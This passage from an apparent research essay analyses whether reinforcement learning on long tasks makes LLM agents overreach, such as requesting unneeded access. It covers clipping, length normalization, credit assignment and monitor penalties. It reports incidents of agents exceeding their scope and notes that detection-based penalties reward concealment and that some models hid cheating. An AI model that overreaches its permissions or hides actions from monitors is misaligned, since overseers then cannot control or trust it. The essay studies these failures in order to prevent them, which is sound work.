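Commenters on the post also disagreed about what the training had strengthened. Turner took the result as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter pointed out in reply that a gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, which need not be the computation that produced the text. If training mainly strengthens what the model writes, a state such as desperation is less likely to spread if it leaves no trace in the text.

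Inoculation may also leave part of a link in place. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models which behaved well in standard evaluations could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even a harmless instruction, or one with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehavior if its form was similar. Training on the model's own outputs and including its reasoning generally reduced the effect without eliminating it. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation when training its production models.

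Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked it to put its answers into a code template that resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3%. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples also left some misbehaviour that such cues could trigger. To find out whether an agent has kept a linked habit, such as asking for access it doesn't need, a developer would therefore have to test it in sessions that resemble its training sessions.

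## Algorithms that strengthen habits whatever the reward

The proof that training neither reinforces nor discourages an idle action on average assumes that training follows the policy gradient exactly. Real training software takes shortcuts to save computing time and keep updates stable, and some of these make an action more or less common even when it has no effect on reward. Unlike chance drift, this bias affects every copy of an agent, and it can occur even when the action is not correlated with success.

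### A cap that common choices never reach

When developers reuse one batch of runs for several gradient steps, the policy can move too far from the one that produced the batch. *Clipping* is a cap on how far the updates from one batch may move a token's probability. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio $r$ of its new probability to its old one and maximizes

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

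where $\hat A$ is the run's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. In a run that scored above average, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value. In a run that scored below average, it stops once its probability drops below 0.8 times the old value. The next batch starts with fresh caps.

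Because the caps are proportional to the old probability, they leave common tokens more room than rare ones. Suppose the agent chooses between two tokens:

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Upper cap | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| Lower cap | 0.68 | 0.12 |

The common token's upper cap of 1.02 never binds, because no probability can exceed 1. Successes can therefore keep raising the common token's probability, while successes with the rare token stop raising its probability after a gain of three percentage points. The lower caps have the opposite effect, since failures can lower the common token's probability by 17 points but the rare token's by only three.

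The net effect on a policy's randomness depends on both caps. Researchers measure randomness by *entropy*, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when many options share it. Park, Kim and colleagues prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that under certain conditions the upper cap lowers entropy and the lower cap raises it. The result does not hold for every policy, because it relies on a typical feature of pretrained language models, which give most of the probability to a few tokens. Developers can shift the balance by changing the caps. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, loosens the upper cap on rare tokens so that their probabilities can increase more.

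When developers take only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is exactly 1, neither cap binds, and the bias disappears.

### Random rewards and a habit of writing code

The best-known evidence for this kind of bias comes from rewards that had nothing to do with the model's answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. In one condition, each answer earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of its content. After 300 updates, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points under correct grading. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Other probabilities of random reward, from 0.001 to 0.7, gave similar gains at different speeds, while a probability of zero produced no change.

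When rewards are random, every choice the model makes is incidental, but training still strengthened its habit of reasoning in Python code, which it could write but not run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code this way. Training with uninformative or wrong rewards raised this share to about 90% or more. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, so the habit could raise accuracy, but it can't explain the whole gain. At those rates, a model that always wrote code would be right 60.9% of the time, 11.5 points above the starting accuracy of 49.4%. The other 10 points would have to come from better answers with code, without it, or both.

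A set of slides on the experiment, also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), attributes the growth in code use to clipping, using the example of the token at 0.85. When the researchers removed clipping, results varied more and showed little or no improvement on average. The slides describe as intuitive but inaccurate the explanation that random rewards landed on code more often because most answers contained it, since random failures landed on code just as often. That explanation is another form of the first premise of the hitchhiking argument.

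A bias toward existing habits raises accuracy only if the habits are good, as Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, points out in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were small on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The model was also unusually sensitive to its prompt. According to the slides, adding meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points without any training. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore reflect skills the model already had.

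### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about whether clipping caused the gain. In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL, which stay close to the true policy gradient, left accuracy flat under random rewards. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. That looks more like chance drift than a consistent push toward better answers.

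The same note includes a cleaner test, a choice between two options with equal expected reward. GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. Neither skill at mathematics nor memorized questions can explain this result, so it is the clearest evidence that a standard algorithm can strengthen a habit that does not increase reward.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with similar settings and got a different result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy often improved without clipping, from 64% to about 70% on average over six runs, and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. For these settings, Chen and colleagues estimate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they conclude that clipping supplies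 no meaningful learning signal.

The difference in size is weaker evidence against clipping as the cause of higher accuracy than the training runs are. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so a correction that always pointed the same way would outweigh noise 17 times its size after about 300 responses.

The model's entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which fits the proposed bias. Clipping thus made the model's usual choices more dominant whether or not they were good. Park and colleagues attribute gains from random rewards to falling entropy, but Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could improve while entropy rose and stall while it fell. This disagreement is about accuracy, which need not improve when a habit becomes more common.

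Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs went from 66% to 74% with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only went from 48% to 49%. The researchers suggest that random rewards do less damage to models that are already right most of the time. Their formula can explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they improve, because the total advantage of correct answers averages zero at every level of accuracy.

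Memorized test questions may also have contributed to the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when training used newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of the random-reward gains an open question.

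An informative reward can also weaken a habit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on logic puzzles with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often, while random rewards did not significantly reduce its code use. The paper also reports that uninformative or wrong rewards improved a Llama model's performance on two kinds of puzzle, although that model almost never wrote code before or after training.

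### Padding in failed runs

GRPO's original formula divides by run length, a step called *length normalization*. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this reduces the penalty on each token in long failed answers. In the earlier example of one success in eight, a failed run had an advantage of −0.38. If all calls are equally long, each call in a failed run of 200 gets −0.0019, and each call in a failed run of 2,000 gets −0.00019. In successful runs, the formula gives each token more credit when the answer is short. Correct answers therefore tend to get shorter and incorrect ones longer. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops the division.

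Length normalization can also encourage padding that does not affect success. Suppose the agent may add 50 useless checks to a run of 200 calls, and does so with probability $p$. If its chance of success at that point is $v$ and the baseline is $b$, the average push on the log-odds of padding is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(v-b)\left(\frac{1}{250}-\frac{1}{200}\right)$$

The last bracket is negative, so the update discourages padding when the agent is doing better than the baseline and encourages it when the agent is stuck, with a success probability of 0.05 against a baseline of 0.42. Without the division by length, the update would have no effect on padding in either case.

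The effect grows with how much the action lengthens the run. The padding lowers the weight of each call by 20%. An access request that adds 50 tokens to a run of 50,000 lowers the weight of each token by only 0.1%, so training reinforces it about 1/200 as strongly. Training would reinforce a long search through other people's machines more than the request, because the search spreads the penalty for failing over many more tokens. An agent trained this way could learn to keep searching when it is stuck, even if searching never helps.

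Many newer versions of GRPO weight every token in a group equally, which largely removes the incentive to pad. But long runs then have more total influence, which can create a different bias.

### When the sampler and the learner disagree

Developers often generate runs with settings that exclude unlikely tokens. For example, the sampler may choose only among the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. The model being trained on these runs still gives some probability to the excluded tokens. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) analyses how this mismatch affects training.

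Suppose the learner gives three options probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and the sampler excludes the third, which raises the other two to about 0.876 and 0.124. If the advantages in the update are positive on average, they move the learner toward the sampler, making the most common option more likely and the excluded one less likely. Negative average advantages move the learner away from the sampler, so the excluded option becomes more likely even though the agent never took it.

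GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the runs in a group, but their average over tokens is negative when every token has the same weight, because long runs count for more and fail more often. This negative average raises entropy.

Whether entropy rises or falls can depend on how the algorithm treats runs that hit the length limit. In mathematics experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, counting these runs as failures raised entropy, while leaving them out of the update but still counting them in the baseline lowered it. The difference almost disappeared when the sampler used the learner's exact probabilities.

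Common safeguards did not stop the drift. Correcting with probability ratios left 98% of it, and making four clipped updates per batch multiplied it by seven. Restricting the learner to the same tokens as the sampler removed the mismatch. After ten updates, this restriction made a 9-billion-parameter model 8.8 points more accurate on held-out problems than uncorrected training did.

Wang and colleagues also show, in a simplified model, that a push away from the sampler speeds up over time while a pull toward it slows down. This could matter for agents that often run out of time or tokens, as about a fifth of the *SWE-Master* runs did. If developers count those runs as failures and exclude unlikely tokens during sampling, training may make many rare actions more likely, not just overreach.

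### Repetition in agent training

Two studies of agents found that repetitive patterns spread during training, although neither used random rewards. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and simulated online shopping, with at most five turns per run. In a gambling game, the model at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later it repeated fixed phrases, a failure the researchers call the *Echo Trap*.

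Runs on the same task often began earning nearly identical rewards before performance collapsed. In one game, the rewards became nearly identical around update 40, and average reward collapsed around update 90. Concentrating training on the tasks with the most varied outcomes delayed or prevented the collapse.

The fixed phrases may have spread because they earned reward early on, so the Echo Trap is weak evidence of a bias independent of reward. Another result from the *RAGEN* experiments conflicts with the hitchhiking argument. Models instructed to reason before acting often stopped doing so when reasoning brought no clear advantage in reward, even though the reasoning had appeared in successful runs.

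*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports that, in longer household and shopping tasks, entropy fell as agents learned to format their tool calls, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again. Li and colleagues attribute the surges to the similarity of successful and failed runs inside the model. An update that makes a failed run less likely also makes similar successful runs less likely, and probability spreads to other behaviour. Shared parameters cause this effect, as they do the link between persistence and access requests.

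In 1,024 runs sampled at different points in training, the agents repeated more sentences during surges and more often selected product features that did not appear on the page. These patterns could persist and build up over later cycles. Adding a training term that separates successful from failed runs inside the model made training more stable. One Llama model's success rate had collapsed to zero, and the added term brought it to almost 80%.

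### Common habits and rare actions

Biases that lower entropy can strengthen an unneeded action only if the agent already favours it in that situation. If an agent rereads an unchanged file 85% of the time, the upper cap favours rereading. If it starts a spare server 20% of the time, the same cap favours leaving the server off. The same applies to overreach, so an agent that usually opens new sessions with unnecessarily broad permissions could come to do so more often, while one that requests access to an unrelated repository once in 1,000 runs would tend to do so even less.

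The upper cap also slows the reinforcement of rare actions that do earn reward. If each batch can raise an action's probability by about a fifth, the action needs about 34 batches to go from 0.1% to 50%.

Biases that raise entropy can make rare actions more common, but they also produce more malformed commands and other useless output. A large increase in entropy would therefore tend to harm performance and be easy to notice. A small increase could go unnoticed, but very rare actions would still be rare.

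These experiments measured accuracy, entropy, code-style reasoning, repetition and invented product features, but not overreach. To test overreach directly, developers could take an agent that usually accepts an unneeded permission and train several copies on random rewards with clipping and several without it. They could then count how often each copy accepts the permission. Since no action would affect the reward, a rise across only the clipped copies would suggest that clipping was the cause.

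## Methods that give credit to individual steps

Chance drift occurs because an idle action receives the score of the whole run. Several methods score steps separately, and they treat idle actions quite differently.

In the one successful run out of eight on a bug-fixing task, the agent makes the correct fix near the end, which raises its chance of success from 0.20 to 0.90. It then rereads an unchanged file and obtains write access to an unrelated repository, but never uses that access. Neither of these later steps changes the chance of success, and the hidden tests pass. GRPO gives all three steps an advantage of +2.65. Exact credit would be +0.70 for the fix and zero for the other two steps.

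### Predicting success after every step

A *critic* is a second network that predicts the outcome from the run so far. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict the probability that the agent will complete the task. A step's credit is the change in this prediction at that step, plus the changes at later steps, which count less the later they come. If the critic were perfect and credit included only the step's own change, the three steps would get exactly +0.70, 0 and 0.

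Errors in real critics can create a bias that the shared score does not have. Suppose the critic overrates runs with the extra access by two percentage points. Training then reinforces the access request as if it had raised the success rate by two points, in every copy of the agent that has such a critic. A critic could easily make this error if persistent runs succeed more often and also contain more access requests.

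Liu and colleagues tested how well ordinary PPO critics rank actions. They sampled several actions from the same point in a run, completed the task several times after each, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The critics ranked actions less accurately further from the end of the run, and in the furthest third they did little better than chance. The new method therefore reduces the weight of its success predictions when they are unreliable. But it computes one weight for a whole batch, so it could miss an error that affects only access requests.

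### Comparing steps taken from the same state

*Group-in-group policy optimization* (GiGPO) does without a critic. It looks for moments when several runs of the same task reached the same observation, and compares how those runs ended. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its step advantage as

$$A^{S}_t=\frac{g_t-\mathrm{mean}(g)}{\mathrm{std}(g)}$$

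where $g_t$ is the reward that followed step $t$, discounted for each step in between, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps taken from that observation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

If one run makes the correct fix where others make a mistaken edit, the fix gets a high score. The access request's score averages zero, apart from the effect of discounting, because runs that make the request succeed as often as runs that don't. In a small group, however, the request can still get a large score by chance. If four runs reach the same screen and only the one that requests access fails, the request gets −1.73 and the other three choices get +0.58 each.

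Runs with the same observation can have different histories, so GiGPO may compare a persistent run with an ordinary one. This adds noise to the update on the request but doesn't bias it, since the group mean is only a baseline. Finding matches is a more practical problem. An agent that edits code over 200 calls will probably seldom see exactly the same screen as another run. A step without a match is compared with all steps on the task, so its credit is again close to the shared score.

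### Judging a step after the run has succeeded

Hindsight methods measure whether an action is more common in successful runs than in general. Researchers proposed the approach in 2019, and Meulemans and colleagues developed it in 2023 into COCOA, the source of the contribution measure used earlier. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{q(s,a)}{v(s)}$$

so the measure, which subtracts 1 from this ratio, equals the advantage divided by the chance of success. It is $0.90/0.20-1=3.5$ for the fix and 0 for the reread and the request. The difficulty is estimating the ratio for a language model, which can choose among an enormous number of possible actions.

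Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model for this. Their algorithm, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. Run the agent eight times on the same task and compute each run's GRPO advantage.
2. Add the successful outcome to the prompt, and have the model compute how probable each action in the run now is. The score is an average over the action's tokens.
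3. Divide each score by the average score of all actions in that run, and limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. Multiply the ratio by the final reward, discounted by 5% for each remaining step.
5. Standardize the results across the group. In successful runs, replace negative values with zero.
6. Add the result to the GRPO advantage and update the policy.

The third step departs from the theory. The ratio should compare an action's probability given success with its ordinary probability, but HCAPO compares it with the probabilities of other actions in the run. Routine actions can therefore score well. Suppose that, with the outcome in the prompt, the model assigns average token probabilities of 0.60 to the fix, 0.95 to the reread, and 0.70 to the access request. If these were the only steps, their ratios under HCAPO's settings would be 0.96, 1.05 and 0.99, so the useless reread would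 get more credit than the fix.

The fifth step limits how much HCAPO can discourage idle actions. If the access request scores below average in a successful run, this step replaces its negative value with zero, so the request keeps the full +2.65 from GRPO. The request becomes less likely only to the extent that the agent's alternatives at that point earn a bonus.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass through the model. If each action leads to one definite next state, then $q(s,a)$ is simply the success rate from that next state, and the method needs only one number per state:

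1. Run the agent eight times and merge identical states from all the runs into a graph, recording how often each action was taken.
2. Give goal states a value of 1 and failures a value of 0. Set every other state's value to 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, and repeat until the values settle.
3. Credit each step with the logarithm of the next state's value minus the logarithm of the current state's value.
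4. Standardize this credit among all steps that leave the same state, and set it to zero where there is only one.
5. Add the result to the GRPO advantage.

Without the factor of 0.95, merging states could leave detours unpenalized. With it, rereading the file earns no credit because it leads back to the same state, while moving on earns a little. The access request takes a turn, so the state that follows it is worth 5% less than the state the agent would have reached by moving on. Standardizing then magnifies this difference. If 20% of the steps from a state are requests and the rest move on, a request scores −2 and moving on scores +0.5, however small the gap in value.

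The same magnification could also strengthen a useless action. GraphHCA assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current state of the environment, but an agent's plan to persist is in its history. In the earlier example with 20-stage tasks, runs with the access request succeeded more often only because persistent agents made more requests. If the environment's state records the new access but not the plan, GraphHCA would assign a higher value to the state with access. In a large group where 15.5% of runs made the request, the request would score about +2.3. GraphHCA would then directly reinforce the request, which the shared score neither strengthens nor weakens on average.

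### Credit from the checker and from summaries

Many graders combine several checks into one score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use the separate checks to decide which steps deserve credit:

1. Break the grader into individual facts, such as whether the agent bought the right product, and confirm that they reproduce the original score.
2. Search the logs for actions that changed, revealed, finalized or violated each fact.
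3. Find a small set of facts that decided the result, by recomputing the score with some facts altered.
4. Measure how much each of these facts mattered, and divide its credit among the actions linked to it.
5. Limit the size of the correction and add it to the GRPO advantage.

In the bug-fixing run, VICT could link the edit to the tests that now pass. It would probably find no link for the reread or the access request, so both would keep their +2.65. VICT can also miss necessary steps. In one example, the task is to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. Taking, heating and placing the egg earn extra credit, but opening the fridge doesn't, because the grader has no check for it. HCAPO has a similar problem with early preparatory steps. Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging each step's credit with that of the next.

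*Self-Credit* relies on the agent's own account. When the run gets too long for the model's context, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that held critical evidence. The algorithm then matches similar turns across runs and adjusts their advantages:

- In an above-average run, a cited turn gets a bonus. The bonus is larger if at least two successful runs cite a matching turn and no failed run does, and it disappears if both successful and failed runs cite one.
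- In a below-average run, a cited turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failed runs cite a matching turn and no successful run does.
- Turns without a citation keep the GRPO advantage.

An agent could cite its access request as important even if the request was useless. Suppose it did so in every run, and that a citation doubled the advantage in successful runs but changed nothing in failed ones. With a 25% success rate, the request's average advantage would be $0.25\times1.5-0.75\times0.25=+0.19$, so it would be reinforced as strongly as an action that raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Removing the bonus for turns that the agent also cites in failed runs prevents this, provided that those runs include a matching citation.

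Removing the stronger penalty for failures had a similar effect. An 8-billion-parameter model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer, probably because it was pursuing the bonus, and its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%. Even with all the rules in place, the citations were often wrong. When compared with the searches that found a key document, they scored 58% to 60% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken citations. Citing every turn would have scored 41% to 43%.

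### Gains over the shared score

The reported gains over GRPO are large for all four methods. The table gives success rates in percent for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with GRPO first and the new method second.

| Method | Model size | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 87.0 | 56.8 → 68.5 |
| HCAPO | 7 billion | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5 billion | 71.1 → 95.7 | 64.1 → 81.3 |
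| GraphHCA | 7 billion | 73.4 → 96.9 | 75.4 → 82.4 |
| VICT | 1.5 billion | 72.8 → 91.0 | 56.8 → 81.7 |
| VICT | 7 billion | 77.6 → 93.7 | 66.1 → 83.6 |

*Self-Credit* was tested on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 40.6% with Qwen3-8B and from 33.3% to 47.0% with Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain came from the summaries, since a method that used them without step credit reached 32.1% with the 8B model and 36.9% with the 32B model. The test set had only 83 questions.

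The table does not reliably show which method is best. For the larger model on WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in two of the papers and 75.4% in the third, and the higher figure exceeds HCAPO's result. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from earlier work instead of rerunning it, and VICT trained for 300 updates, twice as many as HCAPO. The tasks are also short, with limits of 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

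Control experiments give better evidence that crediting the right steps helps. When Li and colleagues kept VICT's corrections but shuffled the links between actions and facts, the larger model's success rate fell to 79.4% on ALFWorld and 67.3% on WebShop, little better than GRPO. None of these experiments measured unnecessary access or other overreach.

### Redundant steps in trained agents

Tan and colleagues also tracked redundant actions on WebShop, counting an action as redundant if its average token probability was 0.9 or less when the model was given the successful outcome. The share of redundant actions fell steadily during HCAPO training. By the end, the agent's runs averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, so perhaps a quarter of GRPO's steps were avoidable.

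The falling share of redundant steps is weak evidence of better credit assignment because HCAPO trains the agent on nearly the same score that defines redundancy. If the agent only became more predictable, its steps would also seem less redundant. The shorter runs are stronger evidence, but HCAPO's 5% discount per step also favors short successes, so better credit assignment may not be the cause. Counting redundant steps by rerunning tasks with and without each step would separate these explanations.

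Finer credit doesn't always shorten runs. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Self-Credit* agents took about 38 or 39 turns, while GRPO agents took 11 to 13. For the larger model, much of the difference came from the summaries, which let an agent continue after its context fills up. GiGPO cut the smaller model's runs from 10.8 to 6.7 turns, but accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.1%, and the agent never opened a document that contained the answer. Some of the steps it dropped were probably useful.

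VICT applied a correction to only 18.6% of actions on ALFWorld and 15.3% on WebShop. The remaining actions include necessary ones, such as opening the fridge to get the egg, so these figures don't measure redundancy.

### What exact credit leaves in place

With exact credit, the access request gets an advantage of zero whether the run succeeds or fails. This removes random drift from the request's own updates, but it doesn't train the agent to stop requesting access. An agent that requested unneeded access in 20% of its runs would continue to do so in about 20%.

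GiGPO, HCAPO, GraphHCA, VICT and *Self-Credit* do not remove this drift completely, because each keeps the shared GRPO score and adds to it or rescales it. Dropping the shared score could hurt performance. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with the smaller model on ALFWorld, the shared score alone reached 85.9%, step credit alone 84.6%, and an equal mixture 93.1%. Adjusting the mixture for each step raised this to 96.9%.

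Exact credit also does not remove linkage. In the persistent mode example, the useless request would still become more common along with the plan to persist, even though the request itself gets no credit. Inoculation prompting might weaken such a link, but a more accurate estimate of the request's advantage would not.

When overreach increases the reward, assigning credit to individual steps makes the overreach easier to learn. In OpenAI's test-currency case, exact credit assignment could distinguish the payment from the hundreds of checks before it, so the agent would need fewer runs to learn to take the money.

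### Charging for every step

Training can suppress an inert action only if the action lowers the reward. The simplest way to ensure this is to subtract a small amount $c$ from the reward for every call. An unneeded access request then lowers the reward by $c$, so training discourages it.

The charge has to be very small on long tasks. If the agent fixes a bug in one run out of eight and each run takes 200 calls, the expected reward is 0.125. With a charge of 0.001 per call, the charges for a run total 0.2, so the agent does better by giving up at once. For an attempt to be worthwhile, the charge must stay below $0.125/200=0.000625$. With the earlier illustrative figures, a charge that small would take about a million runs to cut the share of runs with the request from 20% to 10%. On a task with 2,000 calls and the same success rate, the limit would be ten times lower.

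A discount avoids the problem of the agent giving up, because it shrinks the reward for success without making it negative. HCAPO and GraphHCA both use a discount factor of 0.95 per step, which leaves 60% of the reward after ten steps, 8% after 50 and almost nothing after 200. A discount suited to a short shopping task would nearly erase the credit for early steps in a long coding task.

Per-call penalties and discounting also treat overreach and ordinary work alike. A second run of the tests is penalized as much as a request for someone else's files, and if it raises the chance of success by less than the penalty, the agent learns to skip it. These methods can even make overreach more attractive, because an agent that uses a password it found avoids the extra calls needed to ask for permission. The penalty also doesn't apply to overreach that takes no extra call, like the unnecessarily broad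 permissions that OpenAI's agent gave its second Codex session. Agents can also avoid some of the penalty by putting several commands into one call.

### Penalizing unauthorized actions

A more selective method subtracts a penalty only for specified actions. Tan and colleagues subtract 0.1 for each invalid command on ALFWorld and WebShop, where success gives a reward of 10. Invalid commands are easy to identify because the environment lists the valid ones. It is harder to check whether an action was authorized, so someone has to write rules or train a monitor to judge it.

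Suppose a monitor detects an unauthorized action with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. For an agent that takes the action with probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\big[(q_1-q_0)-d\lambda\big]$$

For an inert action, $q_1=q_0$, so any penalty makes the agent less likely to take it, as long as the monitor sometimes catches it. Discouraging overreach that helps the agent succeed takes a much larger penalty. If an unauthorized payment raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points and the monitor catches half of these payments, the penalty must exceed 1.8 times the reward for success. The penalty also has little effect on actions that the agent seldom takes during training.

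VICT offers some evidence that penalties of this kind can work. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer-service requests, and the grader checks that it has followed company rules and left other records unchanged. VICT traces a forbidden change to the action that made it. Li and colleagues give no counts, but they report that agents learned to ask for missing confirmation and to avoid irrelevant database writes. With Qwen3-8B, success rose from 39.1% under GRPO to 56.6% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 45.1% on airline tasks.

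A penalty that depends on detection also rewards concealment. With a penalty of 2, an agent that lowers its chance of detection from 50% to 10% gains 0.8 on average, nearly as much as the reward for completing the task. In some of the earlier experiments with open models, a penalty led the model to hide its cheating.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose an authorized request for access raises the chance of success by three percentage points, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of such requests. With the same penalty of 2, the false alarms lower the expected reward as much as a four-point drop in the chance of success would, so the agent learns not to ask for access that it needs and is allowed to have.

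GRPO can exaggerate a small penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all eight runs in a group succeed and one loses 0.01 for an unauthorized action, that run gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had lost 1. If the penalty is part of the shared score, all 200 calls in the run get −2.65, including the correct fix. Applying the penalty only to the offending step avoids penalizing the other calls, but the monitor then has to identify the step as well as the run.

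## Whether overreach rises with horizon

Suppose an agent overreaches on 0.1% of its actions, independently each time. The probability that a run of $n$ actions contains at least one overreach is then

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

The chance of at least one overreach is 4.9% in a run of 50 actions and 86% in a run of 2,000, although the chance per action is the same in both. A company that moves its agents from short tasks to long ones should therefore expect many more runs with incidents, even if training has had no effect on overreach.

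The hitchhiking argument is about the *per-opportunity rate*, which is how often an agent overreaches when it could. Calculating this rate requires counting both incidents and opportunities, and opportunities are hard to count. Anthropic, for example, knew of four serious incidents during cybersecurity evaluations of its Claude models. It scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. In all four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected the agent to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Only runs with a live connection offered the opportunity, but the scan flagged transcripts for signs as slight as a web address, so dividing four by 9.2 million would understate the per-opportunity rate.

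Overreach also comes in bursts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test 122 times and found 19 cases of agents acting beyond its scope. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A 2,000-action run like the one above contains two overreaches on average, but if they came in bursts of ten, only 18% of such runs would contain any. Since one decision usually sets off a burst, it makes more sense to count the decision than the steps that follow.

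### Length in training and length in use

An agent can train on runs of one length and work on runs of another. Let $h(t,H)$ be the per-opportunity rate at the $t$-th opportunity in a run, for an agent that trained at horizon $H$ and has not yet overreached in this run. A run with $n$ opportunities contains at least one overreach with probability

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1-h(t,H)\big)$$

This probability can rise because longer runs offer more opportunities to overreach, because the agent becomes less careful as a run goes on, or because training at a longer horizon has made it more inclined to overreach everywhere. Only a rise with $H$, with $t$ and the situation held fixed, would support the hitchhiking argument.

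Outsiders know little about $H$ for leading models. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that reinforcement learning was running "over a week at most". He expected models trained this way to learn to grab short-term reward, and not to develop the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. A month later, OpenAI described agents whose work may take hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI was describing use, so this does not contradict Shah, but it suggests that some agents may work for longer than they did in training.

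Shah's prediction is about goals, but the hitchhiking argument applies even to agents that have none. An unneeded access request is credited with the run's score whether the training run lasts an hour or a week. Shah's view does imply that if training rewards only what helps within the run, agents should mostly overreach in ways that raise their score on the current task.

### What each explanation predicts

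There are at least six ways to explain why agents on long tasks overreach more often.

| Explanation | Per-opportunity rate | Variation between training runs | Does the overreach have to be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More opportunities | Unchanged | Little | No |
| Chance drift | Unchanged on average | Large, unless the action is rare | No, and useful actions drift less freely |
| Linkage | Rises or falls with training horizon, depending on what the action accompanies | Little, if all copies start from the same model | No |
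| Instrumental value | Rises with training wherever overreach pays | Little | Yes |
| Forgotten instructions | Rises in the later part of a run | Little | No, but the agent is likelier to act if it sees a use |
| Greater capability | Rises for overreach that takes skill, and falls where permitted methods now suffice | Little | Usually |

If the hitchhiking argument is right, the rate should rise with the training horizon in nearly every copy, even for useless actions. Of the six explanations, only linkage can produce this pattern. In the earlier example of an agent with a persistent mode, linkage produced it only partway through training, and an action that usually accompanies caution would become rarer. Length normalization could also produce the pattern for actions that make failing runs longer.

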